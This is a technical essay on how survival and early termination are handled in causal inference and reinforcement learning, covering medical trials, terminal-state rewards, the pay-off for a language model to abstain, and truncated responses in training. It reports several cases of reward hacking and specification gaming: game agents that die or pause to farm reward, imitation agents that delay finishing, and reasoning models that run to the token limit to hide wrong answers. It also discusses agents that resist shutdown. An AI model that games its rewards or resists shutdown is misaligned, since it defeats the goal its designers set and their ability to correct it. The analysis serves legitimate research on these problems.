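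The strictest survival requirement, though, should leave no gain. If ventilation saves some patients of every type, as the main theorem assumes, a policy can match the survival rate of a benchmark that ventilates everyone only by ventilating everyone too. The estimated policy instead left 28 patients unventilated and showed a gain of 2.4 points, which Huang and Jiang acknowledge comes from slightly breaking the survival requirement. A designer who needs the requirement to hold should therefore leave a margin for estimation error.

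The survival requirement in this application also depends on whether a patient's SOFA score was recorded. Huang and Jiang count patients as surviving only if they were alive and had a recorded score at 48 hours, so a living patient with a missing score counts as dead. A policy could meet the requirement partly by treating patients whose scores were more likely to be recorded.

### Nobody knows who the always-survivors are

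Stensrud, Robins and colleagues (2020), in *Conditional separable effects*, object to the whole approach because no one can observe who the always-survivors are, they may be an unusual group, and there may not be any. A doctor therefore can't tell whether advice based on them applies to a particular patient. Zhao, Stensrud and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference for All*, warn that such advice could expose other patients to ineffective or harmful treatment. Under monotonicity, a patient who survives untreated must be an always-survivor, but the doctor learns this only after deciding not to treat.

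Monotonicity is doubtful for ventilation, which carries its own risks. Park and colleagues defend the assumption because ventilation is meant to prolong life, but that purpose is not evidence that it never kills anyone. They couldn't check the assumption in their data because too few patients died.

### Splitting the treatment in two

Stensrud and colleagues propose dividing a treatment into a component that affects survival and a component that affects only the outcome. Suppose a chemotherapy drug slows cancer and also causes nausea by acting on certain receptors in the brain. Chemists might be able to modify it so that it still slows the cancer but no longer causes nausea. If everyone gets the cancer-slowing component, the same people should survive with either version of the drug, and comparing the survivors is fair. The *conditional separable effect* is

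E[Y(a_Y = 1, a_D) − Y(a_Y = 0, a_D) | alive under a_D],

where a_D is the survival component, which is the same for everyone, and a_Y is the other component. In a trial that assigned the components separately, researchers could see exactly who belonged to the group in question.

This approach needs three assumptions of its own. The first, *partial isolation*, is that the outcome component doesn't affect survival by any route. It would fail if nausea weakened patients so much that some died. The second is that the two components given together have the same effects as the original treatment. The third, needed to estimate the effect from an ordinary trial of the original treatments, is a set of *dismissible component conditions*, which in practice mean that researchers have measured whatever affects both survival and quality of life.

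Experiments could show these assumptions to be false, which is an advantage over principal ignorability. For example, if changing the outcome component changed the death rate in a four-arm trial of the components, partial isolation would be false. No experiment can test principal ignorability in this way, because that would require observing the same person's survival under two treatments.

Stensrud and colleagues applied the idea to a trial of 487 men with advanced prostate cancer, who received either docetaxel and estramustine or mitoxantrone and prednisone. After a year, 79% of the docetaxel group and 72% of the mitoxantrone group were alive. Among survivors, quality of life had fallen by 4.4 points in the docetaxel group and 9.1 in the mitoxantrone group, on a scale of 0 to 100.

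They treated docetaxel and mitoxantrone as the survival components and estramustine and prednisone as the outcome components. They estimated that if men on docetaxel had taken prednisone instead of estramustine, their quality of life would have fallen by 5.5 to 6.1 points, depending on the method. Estramustine therefore looks better by only one or two points, and the 4.7-point gap between the two groups of survivors is a poor estimate of its effect. The estimates are very uncertain, partly because only 152 of the 368 survivors had their quality of life measured.

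Zhao and colleagues reanalysed the trial and estimated a one-year benefit of 6.0 points for always-survivors, but a separable effect of only 1.2. Both confidence intervals include zero. The two effects are also defined differently, because only the always-survivor effect includes any improvement in quality of life that comes from slowing the cancer.

Separable effects can confine the trade-off between quality of life and survival to one decision, though they don't tell a doctor how much quality of life to give up for a longer life. If partial isolation holds, choosing between estramustine and prednisone by quality of life alone can't cause any additional deaths, but choosing between docetaxel and mitoxantrone still means weighing survival. If partial isolation fails, a policy that picks the outcome component by quality of life could again lead to deaths that don't affect its score.

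### Including everyone

Zhao and colleagues also propose measures that cover all patients. One compares each patient's quality of life under two treatments over the time the patient would be alive on both. Someone who would die after eight months on one drug and ten on the other contributes eight months. Another measure describes the patient's quality of life during the two extra months, which an analysis of always-survivors would ignore.

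In the prostate-cancer trial, the estimated benefit of docetaxel and estramustine was 4.3 points at the end of the shared time but only 1.5 when averaged over all of it. The treatment added about 18 days of life during the first year, and we can't tell from the data whether those days were good or bad. All these estimates assume that no man would have lived longer on mitoxantrone and prednisone (monotonicity). Stensrud and colleagues had rejected that assumption for the same trial, because the two chemotherapy drugs may work better against different tumours.

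## Setting the reward for ending a task early

A program that learns from rewards needs a value for every situation it can reach, including the one after its task has ended. Most software sets that value to zero. This can lead the program to end the task immediately if the rewards for continuing are negative, or to avoid ever finishing if they are positive.

### What the agent adds up

An agent tries to maximise its *return*, the total of its future rewards:

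G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₖ is the reward k steps from now, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60% as much as an immediate one. If γ is below 1, the total stays finite even when a task never ends. For example, a constant reward of r per step adds up to r/(1 − γ).

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual way to apply this formula to tasks that end. After the last step, the agent enters an absorbing state, where it earns 0 at every step. These zeros don't change the total, so programmers generally leave the absorbing state out of the code, which makes it easy to forget that someone chose its reward.

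Suppose a task takes ten steps, and the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 5 for success. Ignoring discounting, finishing earns −10 + 5 = −5 and quitting before the first step earns 0, so the agent should quit. It can also wander without finishing until it reaches a limit of 50 steps. The table shows what happens if the designer adds 1 or 2 points to the reward for every step.

| Reward per step | Quit at once | Finish in ten steps | Wander for 50 steps | Best choice |
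|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −5 | −50 | Quit |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | Finish |
| +1 | 0 | 15 | 50 | Wander |

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best when all runs last equally long, because every policy gains the same amount. Here, an agent gains more the longer it keeps going. This problem would disappear if the agent also received the constant in the absorbing state. For example, adding 2 points to each of the 50 steps, including those after the end, would raise all three totals in the first row by 100, and quitting would still be best.

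A designer can also discourage quitting with a penalty, but the penalty may need to be large. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, an agent that loses 1 point per step forever has a return of −1/(1 − 0.95) = −20, so staying is better than quitting only if the penalty is more than 20 points. When γ is 0.99, the penalty must be more than 100.

The penalty can be smaller if the agent has already learned to reach the goal. In the ten-step task with γ at 0.95, finishing is worth about −4.9, so a penalty of 10 is enough to keep a trained agent from quitting. For an agent that has never reached the goal, the estimated return from continuing is −20, so it will take the penalty and quit, and may never discover the goal.

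### A robot that learned to fail quickly

Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, tested this on a simulated double pendulum that an agent must keep upright. The rewards are usually positive, but Kobayashi subtracted 10, the largest possible reward, from the reward at every step, so no step could give a reward above zero. When the value after the end was left at zero, two learning algorithms learned to drop the pendulum, and their average scores fell to 36, from 5,501 for one and 8,662 for the other.

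Such offsets leave the best policy unchanged only if they continue after the task ends. Kobayashi remarks that, in theory, they shouldn't change it, but here the offset stopped when the pendulum fell.

A real robot also learned to fail as fast as possible. It hung from a bar and had to swing its five linked joints in time with one another. A run ended in failure if a motor drew more than one amp. All the rewards were negative and the value after failure was zero, so failing early spared the robot further negative rewards.

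To fix this, Kobayashi estimates what the last state would be worth if the run continued, then subtracts a margin so that any ending looks a little worse than carrying on. With this change, the two algorithms scored 6,020 and 8,132 on the pendulum with negative rewards, and the robot learned to swing. The method also undervalues successful endings, so an agent may keep exploring after it has found a good one. Kobayashi accepts this because undervaluing success mostly wastes time, whereas overvaluing failure can stop the agent from learning the task at all.

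### Learning what the end is worth

The problem is harder to spot when nobody writes the reward by hand. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert. A second program, the *discriminator*, estimates the probability D that a move came from the expert rather than the agent, and the agent gets a higher reward when D is higher. Two common formulas for the reward are −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and log D, which is always negative.

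An agent can learn a good deal from the sign of the reward alone. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot with an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for every move. The positive formula then gives the same positive reward at every step, so the robot got more reward by staying upright. It reached about a third of the expert's score without seeing a demonstration, and did better than a program that copied the expert's recorded moves directly.

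On a task that ought to end, the same formula can reward an agent for delaying the end. In an example from the paper, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An agent could instead go from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. Going back earns almost nothing, because the expert never does it, but the agent collects the reward for the first move twice. With γ at 0.99 and a fully trained discriminator, the detour earns 1.06, compared with 0.77 for the expert's route.

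*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* gives a more general version. Suppose each expert move earns R and every other move earns 0. An agent one move from the goal can finish and collect R, or it can alternate wrong moves with right ones and never finish. Alternating earns a discounted total of γR/(1 − γ²), which is more than R whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.618 and almost 50 times R when γ is 0.99.

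Kostrikov and colleagues' solution, Discriminator-Actor-Critic, learns a reward for the absorbing state instead of assuming it is zero. When a run ends, whether it is the expert's or the agent's, the program adds a step in an absorbing state, which it labels with an extra input. The discriminator then judges this step like any other. If the expert's runs end at a goal and the agent's rarely end, being in the absorbing state looks like expert behaviour and earns a high reward. If the expert keeps going while the agent keeps falling over, it earns a low one. The return from the last step T becomes

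R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γ × r(absorbing state)/(1 − γ).

Using this formula directly made training unstable, so the program learns the same value gradually from the added steps. Kostrikov and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. With the positive formula and a value of zero after the end, the arm failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations, while Discriminator-Actor-Critic learned the tasks quickly.

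### When there are several ways to end

Discriminator-Actor-Critic uses one absorbing state for every ending, which is a weakness if some endings are failures. One test in *Addressing reward bias* uses a room with four doors. Opening any door ends the run, but only the red one counts as success. Discriminator-Actor-Critic succeeded 26% of the time, about as often as an agent opening a door at random would. With γ at 0.99, the absorbing state counts for as much as 99 ordinary steps, and every door leads to it. The discriminator can still give a lower reward for opening the wrong door, but this changes the reward for only one step.

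The paper proposes a "neutral" reward, log D − log(1 − D), which is positive for moves that look like the expert's and negative for the rest. Agents trained with it succeeded 97% of the time. These figures come from only three training runs per method, and the researchers wrote their own version of Discriminator-Actor-Critic, but the gap is very large. Another fix would be to give each kind of ending its own absorbing state, so that the red door could earn more than the others. The software would then have to report how each run ended, not only that it ended.

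Early in training, even the neutral reward gives the agent a reason to end the run, because the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy moves and most rewards are therefore negative. In *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, Wang (2021) compared eight reward formulas on six simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that the expert gets 1. The neutral reward scored about 0 on three of the tasks. The positive formula scored at least 0.91 on all six, and Wang sees this as conflicting with Kostrikov and colleagues' results.

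The conflict is smaller than it looks. Kostrikov and colleagues had said that positive rewards work well where the aim is to survive, and in four of Wang's tasks the run ends if the robot falls. In the other two, a cheetah-like runner and a reaching arm, runs can't end early, and all eight formulas scored at least 0.88. The reward's effect on ending early seems to have mattered more than anything else about its shape. But it doesn't explain every result, because one formula that always gives a reward of at least 1 per step failed on a four-legged robot that can fall. Wang suspects that the formula gave too much reward for moves no expert would make.

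### A pair of tests with opposite answers

A fixed preference for stopping or continuing is easy to detect with two small tasks that Freire and colleagues built, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−. In both, the agent can continue or end the run, but each step earns 1 point in EarlyTerm+ and loses 1 point in EarlyTerm−. The agent should therefore continue in EarlyTerm+ and stop in EarlyTerm−, so an agent with a fixed preference will get one of the tasks wrong.

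The programs that Freire and colleagues tested included three implementations of GAIL, a popular form of adversarial imitation learning. Two of these matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, because they had learned to avoid the exit, which a random agent sometimes reaches by chance. The third had the opposite bias. The researchers trace such biases to code that gives terminal states a value of zero.

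These tests have only one exit, so they would not catch an agent that takes the wrong exit. A designer could check for this by adding a third test with two exits, only one of which the expert uses.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent systems still need to handle this explicitly. *RAPID* (2025), a method for flying drones by camera, learns from expert flights and includes the absorbing state in the equation that links rewards to long-run values. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) discusses object-handling robots, for which positive learned rewards encourage an agent to "stay alive" and never complete the task. It describes subtracting the largest reward the formula can give from every reward, so that none is positive. This is safe if only success can end the run. If the robot could also end the run by breaking the object, the negative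 rewards would encourage it to do so.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the end of a run as a punishment. Its algorithm multiplies both the reward and the discount factor γ by a number α, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the agent breaks more of its constraints, so breaking a constraint works like a risk of death. This deters the agent only if continuing would earn it a positive return. Suppose each step earns −1 and γ is 0.95. Leaving aside the algorithm's other terms, an agent that obeys the constraints has a return of −20, while one that breaks them at every step, with α at 0.5, has a return of about −0.95. The algorithm also adds an offset to every reward before multiplying by α. With an offset of 2, the returns become 20 and about 0.95, so obeying the constraints gives the higher return.

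*Arrive and Survive* (2026) corrects an error similar to leaving deaths out of a denominator. The agents it studies learn to reach goals by comparing the futures that followed different actions. When a failure ends a run, the rest of that future is missing, so the agent overestimates its chance of reaching the goal. Suppose half the runs that take a shortcut survive, and 90% of those survivors reach the goal. Every run on a safe route survives, and 60% reach the goal. The shortcut looks better if only surviving runs are counted. The paper's correction adds the logarithm of the survival probability to the agent's score. In this simplified case, the shortcut's score becomes log 0.9 + log 0.5 = log 0.45, which is lower than the safe route's log 0.6. The corrected agents survived more often and reached more goals in simulated navigation and movement tasks.

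### Game agents that die or pause

An agent may also seek a death that doesn't end the task. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes agents playing the video game Road Runner that learn to get killed at a precise moment on Level 1. The game then makes them repeat part of the level, where they earn more points than on the harder Level 2. The value after this death comes from replaying Level 1, and losing a life takes away too little to outweigh it.

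The researchers trained a second program to block actions that would lose a life on Level 1. They warn that an agent exploring at random can find ways of dying that the blocker doesn't detect, and will then learn to use them. Counting the points from each part of a level only once would remove the reason to die.

Pausing lets an agent avoid an ending. One program learned to play Nintendo games by watching a person play, finding numbers in the game's memory that tended to rise, and searching for button presses that made them rise again. It played Tetris very badly, and just before the piece that would have lost the game, it paused and never resumed. In Bubble Bobble, it paused for about a thousand frames while it kept searching, then found a good sequence of moves, resumed and killed three monsters. The program's objective didn't penalize waiting, so pausing indefinitely was as acceptable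 as pausing to search for better moves.

### Sepsis agents rewarded for survival

Many agents trained on hospital records to recommend treatment for sepsis get their main reward when the record ends. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) reviews several. One from 2018 received 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99. Another used 15 and −15. A third, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support* (2019), used 10 and −10, with 0 at every step before the end. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival* (2022) notes that some researchers used only a penalty for death.

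These rewards treat survival and death as different endings, which avoids the most serious fault, but discounting introduces a milder version of it. Suppose the outcome is decided after five steps on treatment F and after 20 on treatment S, and 80% of patients survive on F and 82% on S. With a reward of 100 for survival, −100 for death and γ at 0.99, the expected return is 57 for F and 52 for S, so the agent chooses the treatment with more deaths because its successes come sooner.

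Penalising only deaths has the opposite effect. If 82% survive on F and 80% on S, F is worth −17.1 and S −16.4, so the agent again chooses the treatment with more deaths, this time because they come later and are discounted more. Setting γ to 1 would remove both errors, and the total would still be finite because every patient's record ends.

The point at which the designer counts a patient as having survived also matters. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) aims to reduce deaths within 90 days but gives a reward of 15 for a discharge and −15 for a death. As described, a patient who goes home and dies a week later would count as a success, much as in Medicare's readmission measure. The agent also loses 0.025 at each step where the patient's organ-failure score stays above zero without changing. This penalty alone gives the agent no reason to prefer an early death,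 since it would take 600 such steps to add up to the penalty for one death.

Rewards that come only at the end slow learning, because it is hard to tell which of many decisions saved or killed the patient. *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) therefore rewards each fall in the patient's predicted risk of death. If f is the predicted risk, the log-odds of death are log(f/(1 − f)), and the reward for a step is the log-odds before it minus the log-odds after it. A fall in risk from 20% to 10% gives a reward of 0.81.

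Without discounting, these rewards add up to the log-odds at the first observation minus the log-odds at the last, so the agent gains nothing by making a record longer or shorter. But the total depends on the last prediction, not on whether the patient lived. Of two patients who start at the same risk, one who dies after a final prediction of 20% scores better than one who survives after a final prediction of 30%. A separate reward for the actual outcome would fix this ranking. The predictions also reflect how doctors treated patients in the past (*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*), so they may be wrong for a policy that treats patients differently.

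### An ideal agent's attitude to death

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows that greater intelligence doesn't prevent these failures, because the agent is not making a mistake. The paper studies AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that can learn any computable environment. No computer could run AIXI, but researchers can prove things about it.

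Martin and colleagues define death as the point after which an agent receives no further observations and so can take no further actions. In AIXI's model of the world, the probabilities of all possible next observations can add up to less than 1, and Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death. They prove that an agent which maximises its return behaves exactly as if death led to an absorbing state with a reward of 0. This is because the return is a sum of rewards weighted by their probabilities, and including death with a reward of 0 adds nothing to it.

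If the designer doesn't explicitly set a reward for death, whether the agent avoids death depends on the range of its other rewards. Suppose the agent knows exactly how its environment works. If rewards run from 0 to 1, it never takes an action that leads to certain death as long as some other action is worth more than 0. If every reward is negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Subtracting 1 from all the other rewards can therefore make an agent that used to protect itself destroy itself.

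An agent that has to learn about its environment can also become overconfident that it is safe, because it can never observe its own death. Suppose it thinks its world is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10% risk of death at every step. After surviving 20 steps, it puts the chance of the risky world at only 11%, because 0.9²⁰ is 0.12 and 0.12/1.12 is 0.11. If it survives that long in the risky world, it will reach the same estimate. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death, on the path it actually follows, shrinks to zero whatever the true risk. An agent that avoids danger doesn't become overconfident in this way. If the only danger is a cliff and it never jumps, it learns nothing about the cliff by surviving. Designers who train many copies can avoid the error by keeping the records of the copies that died.

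Martin and colleagues relate their results to the *shutdown problem*, the worry that an intelligent agent will resist people who try to switch it off. They tentatively suggest giving an agent negative rewards, so that it would destroy itself as soon as it was able to, before it could become dangerous. They admit that such an agent would itself be a safety risk and that giving it a safe way to end would be hard. That difficulty seems serious, because an agent that wants to stop has no reason to avoid other damage on the way. An agent that stops as soon as it can also isn't much use. The theorems are more useful as a warning, and Kobayashi's robot shows that the warning applies to ordinary agents too.

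### Paying a language model to abstain

A language model can end a task early by saying that it doesn't know the answer or can't do the job. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −c and quitting earns q. If the model's chance of success is p, trying is worth p − (1 − p)c, so it should try only if

p > (q + c)/(1 + c).

| Reward for failure (−c) | Reward for quitting (q) | Try if the chance of success exceeds |
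|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| −1 | 0 | 50% |
| −3 | 0 | 75% |
| −1 | 0.5 | 75% |
| −1 | −0.5 | 25% |
| −1 | −1 | 0% |

In the first and last rows, quitting earns the same as failing, so the model should always guess. Most tests are scored this way, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". Whatever the model believes, at least one answer has some chance of being right, so abstaining is never the best choice. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring is a main reason models keep stating falsehoods with confidence.

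Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses on those 40, it gets 70 right and 30 wrong on average. If it abstains on them, it gets 60 right and none wrong. With no penalty for errors, guessing scores 70 and abstaining scores 60. If each error loses 1 point, guessing scores only 40 and abstaining still scores 60.

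Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in the prompt to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With q at 0, the formula above gives a threshold of t. A threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 3 (the paper prints 2, which must be a mistake). They want existing tests to adopt the rule, because a separate test for hallucination would have little effect while the main ones still reward guessing. They also want the threshold stated openly so that a model can adjust to it. If the threshold is hidden, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher depends on the penalty.

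If each step of a task carries a penalty k, an agent needs a higher chance of success to justify attempting it. For a task of n steps, that threshold is (q + c + kn)/(1 + c), where q is the reward for quitting and c is the penalty for failing. With c at 1, q at 0 and ten steps at 0.02 each, the threshold is 60% instead of 50%. After five steps, only the remaining five matter, so it falls to 55%. An agent that reconsiders as it works should therefore be more reluctant to quit near the end, unless it has learned that its chances are worse than it thought.

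If the reward for quitting is too high, the model gives up on work it could do. Suppose success earns 1, failure loses c = 1 and quitting earns q = 0.5. A model with a 70% chance of success earns 0.4 on average by trying and 0.5 by quitting, so it quits every time. A sensible q is the expected value of what happens after the model quits. If a person takes over, succeeds 90% of the time and costs 0.3 in wages, that value is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the model is right to quit when its chance of success is 70%. If nobody takes over and the user is left with nothing, q should be 0 or lower, and the model should try.

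Training raises a problem that testing doesn't, because a model can improve with practice. If it solves only 10% of some kind of problem and c is 1, trying earns −0.8 on average and abstaining earns 0. Training would push it to abstain, and once it always abstained it would get no more practice. This is the beginner's problem from the ten-step task. One solution would be to train with many different stated thresholds, including t = 0, where wrong answers aren't penalized. The model would then keep attempting hard problems in some runs while learning to decline them in others.

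## Training on runs that a limit cuts off

When a simulated robot falls over, its task ends and it can earn no more rewards. If it is still walking when the simulation stops at step 1,000, it could have gone on earning rewards, and this is a *cut-off run*. Designers set such limits to save computing time or to restart the agent from varied positions, so the run resembles the record of a patient who is still well when a study closes. If the learner treats the limit as the end of the task, it values the unseen future at zero and learns wrong values for the states that lead up to the limit.

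### How large the error is

Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step indefinitely and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Its discounted return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Many algorithms learn this value by *bootstrapping*, or estimating a state's value as the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. At an ordinary step this gives 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, which is correct. At the last step before the limit, a learner that treats the limit as the end of the task counts only the final reward and estimates the value as 1.

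The error spreads to the other steps. If every step looks the same to the agent and the limit is 50 steps, one update in 50 uses the false value. The learned value V then settles where

V = 1 + 0.99 × (49/50) × V,

which is 33.6. The limit has the same effect as a 2% risk of death at every step. If an exit offered a single payment of 50, the agent should refuse it, but it would accept because 50 is more than 33.6. With a limit of 1,000 steps the learned value would be 91, so the error matters less when limits are long.

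### Two remedies

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) argues that the right correction depends on whether the limit is part of the task.

If the time limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time remains. In the paper's simplest example, the agent can wait for no reward or jump for 1 point, but after jumping it loses a point at every further step. The best plan is to jump at the last moment. An agent without a clock can't tell when that is, so the best it can do is never jump. A simulated one-legged robot that was told the remaining time learned to hop and then dive forward just before the limit. The dive gained it extra distance, and it lost no reward for falling over after the limit. This is the same deadline problem as in heart transplants. A designer who wants the robot to stay upright should not make the limit part of the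 task.

If the limit exists only for convenience, the learner should estimate the future it didn't see. The value it learns towards is

- r, if the task has ended
- r + γv(s′), otherwise, including when a limit stops the run

where r is the reward and v(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. In the example, the last step now gets 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. With this rule, the one-legged robot trained on runs of a few hundred steps and learned to hop for at least a million.

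The rule works for any stop that comes from outside the task, but it needs reliable estimates of what usually follows the last state. The agent must learn these from other runs that pass through similar states, so Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting positions.

The opposite mistake is to estimate future rewards beyond the end of every run, including runs that really ended. Kobayashi tried this on the double pendulum with its usual, mostly positive rewards. One algorithm's average score fell from 5,501 to 1,031, while the other's rose slightly, from 8,662 to 9,357. The algorithm gets no experience after the pendulum falls that could correct a bad estimate, so the result depends on luck and on the algorithm.

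### How software records the difference

Gym, for years the standard toolkit for reinforcement learning tasks, used a single signal, "done", both when a task ended and when a limit cut the run off. A separate field gave the reason, but many programmers didn't know about it. *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, from the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gym's successor, reports that in July 2022 only one of the top four Google results for a tutorial on one popular algorithm handled limits correctly.

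Version 0.26 replaced "done" with two signals, "terminated" for a true ending and "truncated" for a cut-off run. The developers rejected fixes that would have let old code keep running, because its users would never have noticed the error. A learner now needs only

target = r + γ × (1 − terminated) × v(s′).

A limit that belongs to the task counts as "terminated", and the observation should then include the time left.

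Many programs automatically start a new run after a stop, so the observation they return belongs to the new run. The toolkit *Jaxnasium* (2026) therefore stores the old run's final observation separately so that the learner can still estimate its value.

Having two signals doesn't settle which stops belong in which category. Farama's *Handling Time Limits* gives a robot going out of bounds as an example of a cut-off run. That is reasonable if the boundary is only the edge of the laboratory floor, but if there is a staircase beyond it, estimating the robot's future reward as though it could carry on would leave out the danger of falling.

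### Responses that reach the token limit

The same problem arises when language models learn to solve mathematics or coding tasks. The model writes out its reasoning, and a program checks the final answer. Training software limits the response to a set number of tokens, which are short pieces of text. A response that reaches the limit usually has no final answer to check.

GRPO, a widely used training method, samples a group of responses to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average. Responses above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. GRPO has no estimate of what a half-finished response is worth, so it can't bootstrap, and the designer has to decide what a cut-off response earns.

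Suppose a group of eight contains three right answers, two wrong answers and three cut-off responses, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows how far each response is above or below the average. (GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which doesn't change the signs.)

| Treatment of cut-off responses | Right | Wrong | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score them as wrong | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
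| Leave them out entirely | +0.400 | −0.600 | 0 |
| Leave them out of the update but count them as 0 in the average | +0.625 | −0.375 | 0 |

Scoring cut-off runs as wrong gives the model an incentive to finish in time, whether by reasoning more concisely or by guessing. This is fair if users will run the model under the same limit, but if the limit only saves computing time in training, the scoring penalizes sound reasoning for being long.

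Leaving cut-off responses out removes that punishment, but then a response heading for a wrong answer does better by running to the limit. Counting cut-off responses in the average, as *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) does for research agents, reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

*DAPO* (2025) penalizes long responses before they reach the limit. A right answer earns 1 and anything else earns −1. The training then subtracts a length penalty, which is zero up to 16,384 tokens and rises steadily to 1 point at the limit of 20,480, so a right answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5. A cut-off response earns −2, less than a short wrong answer earns, so the model has a reason to finish in time even if it must guess.

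### Measured effects

Scoring cut-off responses as wrong shortens models' responses but sometimes lowers their accuracy. He, Liu and colleagues trained a model this way in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. Its average response fell from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, and its accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, stayed about the same when it was allowed 32,000 tokens. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) reports a 71% gain in token efficiency at a similar limit, but a drop of 4.1 points on AIME. More than 75% of responses to AIME problems exceeded the limit, compared with 15% on an easier test, so the penalty fell mostly on hard problems.

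Some of the damage may come from the algorithm instead of the penalty. According to *DLER* (2025), cutting responses off makes rewards more variable, which biases GRPO's comparisons within each group. Scaling rewards across the whole batch made training more stable and restored accuracy.

*DAPO* popularized leaving cut-off responses out of training. Doing so raised its model's AIME score from 30 to 36, and adding the graded penalty later raised it from 38 to 41. Each change was added to the previous ones, so the size of each gain may depend on the order of the changes.

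The benefit of leaving cut-off responses out of training seems to fade as limits get longer. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared leaving them out with penalising them at four limits. Leaving them out clearly helped at 8,000 tokens, where about 30% of responses were too long at first. It helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000 it lowered scores. The model scored 70.2 on AIME and 45.1 on a coding test with cut-off responses left out, compared with 71.4 and 48.0 with them penalised. The model trained with the penalty stayed ahead even when both could use 64,000 tokens.

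*Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques, found a similar pattern and a likely reason for it. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, many cut-off responses contain sound reasoning that needed more tokens to finish. At 20,000, most are repetitive or would never have stopped, so leaving them out of training mainly keeps failures from being penalized. But the paper also reports that leaving out cut-off responses reduced the share of them that were stuck in repetition, so the practice doesn't always teach a model to ramble.

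### When failures vanish from training

He and colleagues write the accuracy of all responses as

accuracy = share that finish × accuracy of those that finish.

Scoring cut-off responses as wrong rewards a model for finishing more often and for being right more often when it finishes. Leaving them out rewards only the second, which a model can raise by failing to finish when it would have been wrong. Suppose that, of 100 responses, 60 are right, 20 are wrong and 20 are cut off. Accuracy is 60% if cut-off responses count as wrong and 75% (60/80) if they are left out. If 15 of the wrong responses had run to the limit instead, accuracy would still be 60% with cut-off responses counted as wrong, but it would rise to 92% (60/65) with them left out.

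Something similar happened when He and colleagues left cut-off responses out of training. Accuracy among finished responses rose, but the share of responses cut off rose steadily and overall accuracy fell. They say this appears to be "a form of reward hacking". With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the model was no more accurate than before training, perhaps partly because each update had fewer responses to learn from.

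Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, saw a related pattern in coding models. When they left out every cut-off response, responses grew longer, towards the limit, and performance rose quickly and then declined. Leaving out only a random share of the non-repetitive cut-off responses gave steadier training and better final results than leaving out all or none.

Leaving out too many cut-off responses can also stop learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which most of the responses in a batch regularly hit the limit and the software silently discarded them. Each group had too few responses left for them to differ from one another, and the reward stopped improving. Raising the limit solved the problem.

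When an agent works over many steps, another option is to score whatever it has done by the cutoff. *SWE-Master* (2026) trained an agent to fix faults in software. Early on, about 20% of its runs reached a limit, often because the agent kept writing and rerunning tests without submitting its fix. In 24.3% of the cut-off runs, the agent had already fixed the fault. Training collapsed when these runs were scored as zero, and also when they were left out, as an earlier project had recommended.

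The researchers therefore made the software submit the agent's code at the limit and gave the agent half the usual reward if the code worked. Under this rule, continuing until the limit is worthwhile only if it more than doubles the chance of success. They also told the agent after each step how many steps remained, which is Pardo and colleagues' first remedy. Training became stable, though the agent still used most of its 150 steps on many tasks.

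*Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) gives partial credit by having the model answer several problems in one response and rewarding each correct answer completed before the limit. If four responses to a set of three problems are cut off after zero, one, two and one correct answers, their rewards still differ, so the model can learn from them.

*SWE-Master* left out runs in which the machine failed to start, which is much safer because the agent's behaviour had nothing to do with the failure. Other stops can seem unrelated to behaviour when they are not. The system in *T1* (2026) starts more runs than it needs, keeps the first to finish and cancels the rest. In one training step it cancelled 48 of 561 runs. Slow runs are more likely to be on hard tasks, so cancelling them gives the agent less practice on those tasks.

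### Resuming a sample of runs

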